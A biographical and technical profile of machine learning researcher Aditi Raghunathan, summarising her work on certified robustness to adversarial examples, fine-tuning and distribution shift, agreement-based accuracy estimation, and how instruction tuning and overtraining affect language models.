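# Aditi Raghunathan: career and research, from certified robustness at Stanford to Carnegie Mellon

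## Studies in India and the Stanford doctorate on certified robustness, 2012–2021

Aditi Raghunathan is a computer scientist who studies why machine learning systems fail and how to make them reliable. She is an assistant professor in the Computer Science Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and is affiliated with its Machine Learning Department.

Raghunathan received a BTech in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 2016 and a PhD from Stanford University under Percy Liang in 2021, according to her profile on the site of TWIML AI, a machine learning podcast. Her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two papers from 2015, before she received her first degree. One is on probabilistic networks for prediction and diagnostics, and the other, from the Madras department, is on decision trees.

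A decision tree classifies an item by checking one feature after another. Most algorithms that grow such trees from a stream of data check every feature of every item, which is wasteful when each feature costs money to measure. Garlapati, Raghunathan and colleagues (2015), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Online Learning of Decision Trees*, used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to choose the next feature to check. The program received a penalty for a wrong label and a reward for a correct one, and the reward shrank with each further check. On a standard data set of mushrooms with 22 features, it eventually checked an average of 1.1 features per mushroom, at 97.7% accuracy. On electricity data in which the pattern to learn changes over time, its final accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.3% for the best of four other methods.

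Her first Stanford papers, in 2016 and 2017, were about statistical estimation. Adversarial examples became the subject at the start of 2018.

### Terms

A model's in-distribution accuracy is its score on new data of the same kind as its training data. In use, models also receive data of other kinds, such as when a hospital system is used on patients from a different population. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the model's score on the differing data is its out-of-distribution accuracy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

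Raghunathan's later work uses a few more terms. Pretraining is the first, long stage of training on broad data, and fine-tuning is further training on narrower data to teach the model a task or a behaviour. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Overtraining is pretraining a model on far more data than the compute-optimal amount for its size, which is the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task's automatic check without doing the task.

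### Why a proof

Defences against adversarial examples did not last long in 2017. Stronger attacks had already broken defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and training against the Fast Gradient Sign Method, an attack that measures the slope of the model's score at an input and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that harms the prediction. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) recount in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that attackers broke one defence based on transforming the input in five days, and that a single paper broke seven of the defences published at the 2018 ICLR conference. Jacob Steinhardt, then also at Stanford, co-wrote both of Raghunathan's 2018 papers on certificates.

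This kind of training measures the error caused by a particular attack, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case error because a better attack might cause more. Training can therefore reduce the measured error just by making the bound looser. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* that the network's score can come to curve sharply around the training points, so the slope there stops being informative and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise calls the step from "no attack worked" to "the model is robust" invalid, since a failed search doesn't cover every possible input.

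Exact checking existed, but it could take hours for a single image, even on a network of a few hundred hidden units, and training would have needed such a check at every step. Raghunathan and her co-authors wanted an upper bound on the damage, one they could compute quickly and that would never understate it.

For a linear model, that bound is simple to calculate. Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by a margin of 0.5, the weights behind that margin have absolute values that sum to 4, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every input by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each shift reduces the margin by 0.1 times the absolute value of that weight, so the margin falls by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The correct class still leads by 0.1, so the answer is certified. If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the margin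 can fall by 0.8, which is more than the original lead, so the answer cannot be certified. The break-even point is a change of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 per input.

### The certificate for two-layer networks

In a neural network the effective weights change from place to place, because hidden units switch on and off as the input moves. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of the weights with the gradient, the list of slopes of the margin with respect to each pixel. Moving from the original image to the altered one, the margin changes by the accumulated slope along the way. Write ε for the largest change allowed per pixel. Then

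margin after any attack ≥ original margin − ε × G,

where G is the largest value that the absolute slopes can sum to anywhere within reach of the attacker. Taking the maximum over the whole region is what separates this from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which uses the slope at one point only.

G is still too hard to compute directly. But in a network with one hidden layer, the input affects the slopes only by determining which hidden units are on. Raghunathan and her coauthors therefore let each unit's switch take any value between 0 and 1, even if no real image could produce that combination, which can only raise the maximum. The resulting quadratic problem (one that multiplies pairs of unknowns) closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a network of points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Goemans and Williamson found a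 good approximation in 1995, and the certificate uses their method.

The method puts all the unknowns in one vector *y* and forms the matrix *P* of every product of two of its entries. The quantity to maximise is then a weighted sum of the entries of *P*, and the only hard part is requiring *P* to come from a single vector. The relaxation replaces that requirement with two conditions that every genuine *P* meets. The diagonal entries are at most 1, and *P* is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. This kind of problem is called a semidefinite program. It is convex, so a solver can find its true maximum rather than stopping at a local one. Because the relaxation searches a larger set than the original problem, its answer can be too high but never too low. An overestimate can therefore make the method miss certificates that a tighter bound would give, but it can't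 produce a false certificate.

Applied to an ordinary network, the bound was close to useless. The authors' answer was to train the network so that the bound would be good, and for this they needed its gradient at every step, without solving a semidefinite program each time. Here they used duality. Every such maximisation has a partner problem, the dual, which is a minimisation with the same optimal value, and any trial solution to the dual already gives a valid upper bound. In this case the dual involves a vector of extra variables *c*, and its value is

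*D* × (largest eigenvalue of *M* − diag(*c*), or 0 if that is negative) + the sum of the positive entries of *c*,

where *M* is a matrix built from the network's weights and *D* is its size. The training procedure adjusts *c* and the weights together. The costly part of a step is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix, which standard software does fast, and a usable certificate comes out of training as a by-product.

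The test used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network with 500 hidden units misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and its certificate guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 (on a scale where black to white is 1) can push the error above 35%. The strongest attack tried, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, raised the error to 16%, so the true worst case is between 16% and 35%. A network of the same shape trained directly against PGD had an error of only 11% under that attack, but it had no meaningful guarantee.

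Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, later a frequent co-author of Raghunathan's, published a similar approach based on linear programs at nearly the same time. Their approach extended beyond two layers, the limit of the semidefinite certificate, and guaranteed an error of at most 5.7% on the same task for a four-layer convolutional network.

### Deeper networks, at a price

The second 2018 paper removed that restriction with a different relaxation. Most networks use ReLU hidden units, which output their input *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Raghunathan and colleagues noticed that the three conditions *z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x* and *z*(*z* − *x*) = 0 completely determine the output *z*. The last condition forces *z* to equal either 0 or *x*, and the first two ensure it is the larger of them. All three are linear or quadratic, so the step from products to a semidefinite matrix works again, now with every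 layer's units in one matrix.

The gain comes from having all the units in one matrix. A linear program bounds each ReLU separately, so it allows combinations of outputs that no input could produce. The semidefinite program rules out many of these. For a single unit the linear bound is tighter, but for a layer of *m* units with random weights and *d* inputs, it grows like *m* × *d*, while the semidefinite bound grows only like *m*√*d* + *d*√*m*.

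The paper compared the methods on three MNIST networks, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. None had been trained specifically for the new bound.

| | Two layers, trained on the earlier gradient bound | Two layers, trained on Wong and Kolter's linear bound | Four layers, trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that a PGD attack causes | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Guaranteed ceiling, new semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
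| Guaranteed ceiling, linear bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Guaranteed ceiling, earlier gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The last column matters most because people already trained networks against PGD. The apparent robustness of the network in that column turned out to be largely real. Its error under attack was at most 18%, while the linear method gave no useful guarantee. The first column shows that the earlier 35% guarantee was loose, since the bound for the same network fell to 20%.

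The new semidefinite program had to be solved separately for each image, which took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The earlier semidefinite program depended only on the weights, so one solution per pair of digits worked for all images. At 25 minutes each, the 1,000 test images used for each figure would take one such machine more than two weeks. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, were too large for the available solvers. In 2020 Raghunathan co-wrote a paper on a memory-efficient version with Sumanth Dathathri, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others.

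### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Training a network against attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and certificates don't prevent this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a standard network reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0.8% under attack. Training against PGD raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 87.3%.

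Some researchers thought the conflict between robustness and accuracy was unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two goals conflict in a simple setting and argued that robust models learn fundamentally different features. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and "boundary error", and used this split to design TRADES, a training method that balances the two.

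In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues did not think the conflict between robustness and accuracy could be inherent in the cases people cared about, because the changes to the inputs are too small for humans to notice, so humans classify them both accurately and robustly. They also found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, which points to a shortage of data.

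A three-dimensional example illustrates their explanation. The true rule is *y* = 1·*x*₁ + 0·*x*₂ + (some multiple of *x*₃), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). This point fixes the third coefficient but doesn't constrain the first two. A learner that prefers the smallest coefficients sets both to 0, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, forces the first two coefficients to sum to 1, so the learner sets each to one half. The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the inputs' variance along *x*₂ is more than three times their variance along *x*₁, the total error goes up. Correct extra data can therefore hurt when the learner's preference for small coefficients does not match the way the inputs are spread.

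Unlabeled data helps because it shows how the inputs are distributed. Several groups developed robust self-training, the method that uses this data, in 2019, including one made up of Yair Carmon, Raghunathan, Ludwig Schmidt, Duchi and Liang. The method first trains an ordinary model on the labeled data and uses it to label many unlabeled inputs. It then trains a new model against attacks on both sets, which keeps the robust model close to the ordinary one on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the trade-off disappears for linear regression without noise when unlabeled data is unlimited. In that setting, the robust model's ordinary error is no higher than the standard model's, and its error under attack equals its ordinary error.

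On CIFAR-10 the gap narrowed. Adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised the accuracy of PGD training from 45.8% to 58.5% under attack and from 87.3% to 91.8% on ordinary images. TRADES rose from 55.4% to 63.1% and from 84.0% to 89.7%. Both remained below the standard network's 95.2% on ordinary images, and a standard network given the same unlabeled images reached 96.4%, so the theorem only partly describes the results on these photographs. The accuracies under attack were measured against a single 20-step attack, which is the kind of evidence the certificates were meant to replace.

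### Where certification stands

A certificate covers only the changes within its stated limit. The 2018 certificates covered small shifts in pixel values, but Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out that many successful attacks use plainly visible alterations, or rewordings that keep a text's meaning, for which no agreed mathematical description existed. A 2019 paper with Robin Jia extended certificates to one such case, the substitution of words. The 2018 work was also limited to fully connected networks with a few hundred hidden units, applied to handwritten digits.

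Both limits have since moved, the second considerably further than the first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen tools on benchmarks that include networks for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photograph collections and a vision transformer. The rules allow at most six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per question for a set of 100. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is closer in lineage to the linear relaxations of 2018 than to the semidefinite ones. It passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

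Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem", and researchers still face the choice that Raghunathan faced as a student. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that complete verifiers give definite answers but do not scale, while those that scale give guarantees only relative to a relaxation. One way to address this is still to train networks to be easy to certify, as the first 2018 paper proposed.

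### Thesis and fellowships

In her Stanford thesis, *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees* (2021), Raghunathan attributes slow progress to "computational and statistical roadblocks". This is a fair way to divide the work above, with certificates under the first heading and the need for data under the second. Liang supervised the thesis, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma sat on the committee. The thesis won Stanford's Arthur Samuel Best Thesis Award, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of her later funders.

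Raghunathan received two fellowships in 2018. *Announcing the 2018 Google PhD Fellows* (Kim, 2018) lists her among that April's 39 recipients, eight of them in machine learning. In May, Open Philanthropy named her to the first group of its AI fellowship, seven students chosen from more than 180 applicants. They shared about $1.2 million over five years. The funder wanted people who would make the long-term effects of AI central to their research. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes Raghunathan, then in the second year of her PhD, as interested in making machine learning "provably reliable and fair, especially in the presence of adversaries".

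## The Berkeley postdoc and the faculty post at Carnegie Mellon

After her doctorate in 2021, Raghunathan became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley AI Research, the AI laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. She started at Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor in 2022 and still held that rank in April 2026, according to Princeton University's notice of her talk there, *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (2026). Her two best-known papers from 2022 list her at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon rather than Berkeley. She wrote the one listing Stanford with colleagues from that university.

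Both papers are about distribution shift rather than deliberate attacks. A certificate needs a stated limit on how much the input can change, and nobody can state one for a hospital's new scanner or a city where a self-driving car has never driven. Raghunathan and her co-authors therefore asked which training choices make a model less accurate on unfamiliar data, and whether they could measure the drop in accuracy without labeling that data.

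### How fine-tuning damages good features

In a pretrained image network, the lower layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. To adapt the network to a new task, people usually attach a new head with random weights and train on labeled examples. Linear probing trains only the head. Full fine-tuning trains every layer, and it usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy because the features can adapt to the task.

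Ananya Kumar, Raghunathan, Robbie Jones, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning a whole pretrained model usually gives better accuracy than training only its final layer, the head, on familiar data, but often gives worse accuracy on unfamiliar data. They attribute this to the head and the features being trained at the same time, while the features change only in the directions that the training data covers.

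For example, suppose a model has two inputs and a single feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the correct output is twice that feature. The feature is already perfect, so the model only needs a head, which here is one multiplier. In every training example, *x*₂ happens to be 0. Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning starts the multiplier at 0 and adjusts it together with the feature's weight on *x*₁, while the weight on *x*₂ stays at 1 because *x*₂ is always 0 in training. With very small steps, training ends at a multiplier of about 1.25 and a weight on *x*₁ of about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but it outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

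Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. Training leaves the features unchanged in directions it doesn't cover, so the model is accurate there only if the head gets close to its ideal value. A random head usually starts far from that value, and because the head and features change together, moving the head that far also changes the features a lot in the covered directions, which causes errors there. The model therefore makes errors on some inputs whether or not the head gets close to its ideal value. The proof gives a minimum error that holds throughout training and grows with the initial head's distance from the ideal one.

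The theorem therefore predicts that stopping fine-tuning early won't make it match linear probing. To check this, the researchers chose the settings for both methods, and the stopping point for fine-tuning, by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test data itself, an advantage neither would have in practice. Linear probing still averaged 67.1% accuracy on that data, compared with 61.3% for fine-tuning.

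The remedy is to do linear probing first, then full fine-tuning from the head it produced. In the example, the multiplier would start at 2 and the training error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Other researchers had used this method before, but not to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. The linear probing step adds little computation.

The experiments used six training sets and ten out-of-distribution test sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

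| | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet (trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy of the CIFAR-10 training set) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Most of linear probing's seven-point lead over fine-tuning comes from three test sets. The gap was 24 points on DomainNet and about 18 on each of two others, one of artistic renditions and one of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. On five more sets it was between 2.5 and 6 points. Fine-tuning won on the two sets that closely resemble their training data, as the theory would suggest, because such data has few uncovered directions.

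Direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but not large. The two-step method moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The result also depends on good pretrained features. With features from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better even on unfamiliar data. The proof that the two-step method works covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to transformers, using a theory that approximates a network's training by a linear model around its starting point. It adds that linear probing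 also helps by making the head's weights larger, which reduces how far the features move during fine-tuning.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Even a well-tuned model can lose accuracy in a new setting, and its owner would like to know how much. Labels from the new setting are often expensive, while unlabeled inputs are plentiful.

In a 2021 paper, John Miller, Rohan Taori, Raghunathan and others plotted models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy and found that the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line. Anyone who knows the line can predict a model's accuracy in a new setting from its in-distribution accuracy, but fitting the line requires labels from that setting, which people lack.

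*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Christina Baek, Yiding Jiang, Raghunathan and Zico Kolter, gives a way to find the line without those labels. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

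The lines are straight on the probit scale. The probit of a percentage, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that share of the curve to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 90% is about 1.28. With slope *a* and intercept *b*, the two relations are

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*

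Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution agreement) + *b*.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 95% of familiar inputs and 84.5% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 64.5%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.3. A model with 90% accuracy on the familiar inputs has a probit of 1.28, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 is about 0.72, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of about 77% on the new inputs. The calculation uses labels only to measure the original 90%.

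A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. Subtracting one relation from the other removes the intercept and gives an equation for each pair of models:

average out-of-distribution accuracy = out-of-distribution agreement + *a* × (average in-distribution accuracy − in-distribution agreement),

with every quantity on the probit scale. Three models are enough to solve for each one's accuracy. They can even be snapshots from a single training run, although the estimates are then slightly worse.

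Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. On satellite images from new times and regions, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10.1, the error was 1.1 points. The strongest competing method, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, did better on a remake of the large ImageNet photograph collection, with an error of 1.1 points compared with 2.1.

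The paper's introduction slightly understates the error, giving it as no more than 2 points wherever the phenomenon holds. The error was 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10 and the only data set where the two slopes differed significantly (0.768 and 0.839).

### When the method fails

The line does not always appear. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital, models with similar accuracy at the original hospitals varied widely at the new one. Agreement between models was scattered too, so a user could have spotted the problem without labels. Confidence-based methods give no such warning, and this is the main advantage over them. The estimates for Camelyon17 were off by 5.5 points. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where the line was also weak, they were off by 5.0, slightly worse than averaging the models'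 confidence.

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Raghunathan, Kolter and Baek, presents a partial fix. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on unlabeled inputs from the new setting as they arrive. One such method, TENT, changes the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, networks with 92–95% ordinary accuracy could score anywhere from 10% to 50%. TENT put the accuracies and agreements almost perfectly on a line and reduced the error of the estimates from 12.0% to 2.3%.

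Miller and colleagues' theory suggests why. For two classes with normally distributed features, the probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from its boundary to the class average, divided by the spread of the features in that direction. If a shift multiplies all the averages by *α* and all the spreads by *γ*, every probit changes by the same factor, *α*/*γ*, and the points form a perfect line. If the shift also changes directions, the probits of different classifiers change by different factors and the points no longer form a perfect line. Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the class averages before and after the noise. It was 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 with TENT, where 1 means identical directions. The slope predicted from *α*/*γ* was 0.753, close to the measured 0.778. The theory accounts for the accuracy line but not for why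 agreement follows it.

There may be no general reason for the two lines to match. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) showed that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts in a simplified network with a fixed random hidden layer. An estimate that uses the wrong intercept would be biased for every model. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found matching intercepts on all the shifts they tested.

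Shared mistakes are more dangerous in practice. If blond people in the training photographs are mostly women, many networks will use sex as a clue to hair colour and make the same mistakes on blond men. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains that such misleading correlations make the models' errors dependent on each other, so the models agree more without becoming more accurate.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison, supports this concern. It tested ten prediction methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models, and scored each method by how well it ranked the models (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order). The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 of the data sets, more than any other method. But it scored only 0.16 on the hair-colour photographs and −0.53 on chest X-rays of a disadvantaged patient group, which means it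 tended to rank worse models above better ones on those X-rays. The other methods mostly failed on these two data sets too.

### Agreement between foundation models

The 2022 experiments mostly used networks trained on one task for many rounds. Foundation models, by contrast, are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. Lightly fine-tuned copies of the same foundation model remain very similar, so they agree too often on new data and make that data look easier than it is.

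*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which Raghunathan wrote with Kolter, Baek and others, compared three ways to make the copies differ: random starting weights for the head, a different order of training examples, and different subsets of the data. Only random heads reliably brought the two lines together. For heads trained on CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and their captions, estimates of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with different subsets. For fine-tuned language models answering questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, in the same order.

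This is in some tension with the fine-tuning result, since the random head that damages features also makes the copies different enough to compare. The CLIP experiment avoids the damage by leaving the features frozen. The language models were trained in full, though with a very small learning rate.

Another solution was to combine different base models. Fine-tuned OPT, GPT and Llama models fell on a common line for question answering and text classification, even though their pretraining data differed. The method did not work for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and the paper leaves long-form writing for future study. It also advises against relying on agreement alone. Raghunathan still opened her April 2026 Princeton talk with the method.

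### The AI Reliability Lab

Raghunathan's group, the AI Reliability Lab, aims to build reliable, aligned and trustworthy AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (2026). ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi* lists 67 publications, counting the workshop and conference versions of some papers separately.

Raghunathan's group works closely with Kolter's. Baek wrote at least six papers with both professors between 2022 and 2025, including the three on agreement above. Sachin Goyal also wrote several with both, on filtering training data and on why language models ignore the text a user gives them. Other frequent junior co-authors are Jacob Springer, Ziqian Zhong and Chen Henry Wu. Shared authorship doesn't establish who supervised whom.

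Raghunathan listed four undergraduate and master's advisees on her homepage in 2025, including one she co-advised with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Her former students include Suhas Kotha, who worked on catastrophic forgetting and language model embeddings before starting a doctorate at Stanford, and Aman Mehra, who worked on the 2024 agreement paper.

Raghunathan has written papers with several colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, according to the list on Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 page. Graham Neubig and Daniel Fried, who both work on language, joined her, Springer and Kotha on a paper about turning language models into tools for comparing texts. Fried also worked with her, Wu and Ruslan Salakhutdinov on attacks against AI agents that process both images and text, continuing the adversarial work of her doctorate. Zachary Lipton has written with her on data filtering and distribution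 shift.

### Funding and awards

Raghunathan's doctoral fellowship from Open Philanthropy still supported her when *Agreement-on-the-Line* appeared. By 2024 her group also had money from Apple, Google and the AI2050 programme, according to her biography for the ICLR conference.

In 2022, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made Raghunathan an Early Career Fellow in its AI2050 programme for a project on AI systems with guarantees across a wide range of conditions. The project covers unexpected errors, harmful biases and attacks, and aims for systems that degrade gradually when conditions get worse instead of failing suddenly.

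Her 2025 homepage lists four more honours from her faculty years, without dates:

- The National Science Foundation's CAREER award is a research grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching.
- The Google Research Scholar award supports the work of early-career professors.
- The Okawa Research Award comes from a Japanese foundation that funds research in information and telecommunications.
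- *Forbes* magazine included her in the science category of 30 Under 30, its list of notable young people.

In 2026 she received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which recognizes early-career researchers in the United States and Canada for their achievements and promise. The Sloan Foundation's *2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (2026) lists 126 recipients, five of them from Carnegie Mellon. Each gets $75,000 to spend on research over two years. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had sat on Raghunathan's thesis committee at Stanford, also received a fellowship that year.

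## Why more training can leave a language model harder to adapt, 2024–2026

Raghunathan's 2022 work showed that fine-tuning can distort the features of a pretrained image model. From 2024 her group studied related damage in language models, first during fine-tuning and then during pretraining. In both cases the usual scores kept improving while the model got worse in some other way.

### Relying less on the prompt

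A language model can answer from the text in its prompt or from what it memorised in pretraining. People often put documents in the prompt because what the model memorised is incomplete or out of date. Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good responses, ought to make it better at using these documents.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on three instruction data sets, for up to two passes over each, and tracked how often each model followed a prompt that contradicted what it had memorized. The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about fictional world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

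Reliance on the prompt rose and then fell during fine-tuning. On the fictional events, Llama 2 followed the prompt 40% of the time at the start and almost 90% early in fine-tuning, then gradually less often. In the paper's headline result for the same model, reliance went from 30% to 60% and then back to about 35%. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after the decline began. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the peak often came well before the model had seen all the fine-tuning data once. Goyal and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the work at ICLR 2025.

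One of their tests asks for the capital of France after a passage that implies it is Lyon. A model that follows the prompt answers "Lyon", and one that follows its memory answers "Paris". To check whether fine-tuning had simply taught the model more about capitals, the researchers removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals. The decline in following the prompt remained, as it did when they kept only the examples that came with a text to consult.

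The effect depended on whether the model needed the text to answer. If a passage says that an unknown person called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model can get that fact only from the passage. If the passage says the same of Einstein, the model may already have the fact in memory. Early in fine-tuning, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so they dominate the updates and push it towards relying on the prompt. Once it handles them well, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can improve on those by relying on its memory. As a result, if a later prompt says that the capital of France is Lyon, the model has moved back towards answering "Paris".

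Goyal and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They also tested the explanation by removing the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily answer without the text. With those examples removed, the model's reliance on the prompt barely fell, but its benchmark scores were lower than with the full data.

Other remedies had limited success. Adding examples with deliberately false texts, equal to 10% of one data set, helped with the altered biographies but not with the sayings. It also reduced accuracy on a standard reading test from 76% to 62%. Updating only the parameters that control where the model directs its attention helped on the fictional events but not on the other two tests.

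A later study by Wang, Bai and colleagues, *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2025), found a related loss but linked it to the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. The tuned versions rejected a bare false statement much more often, but the difference nearly vanished when the falsehood came in a coherent passage. Some of the lost reliance on context may therefore be reasonable doubt about unsupported claims. Such doubt can't be the full explanation, because the decline also appeared with the coherent passages about fictional events.

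### Longer pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

The group next studied the length of pretraining. A common estimate of the compute-optimal amount is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more, because small models are cheap to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) separately fine-tuned published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The checkpoints were copies of the model that its developers had saved during pretraining. For each one, the researchers chose the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

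Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and his co-authors call this catastrophic overtraining.

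The harm varied with the task and the model. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, while its common-sense reasoning got worse. They saw no harm in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show it.

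*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder result. It also fine-tuned successive checkpoints on conversations, and the later ones produced chat models about as good as the final one did. Prediction error on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly with longer pretraining.

To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, which they call progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Later the improvement slowed, and eventually more pretraining made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning with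 a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

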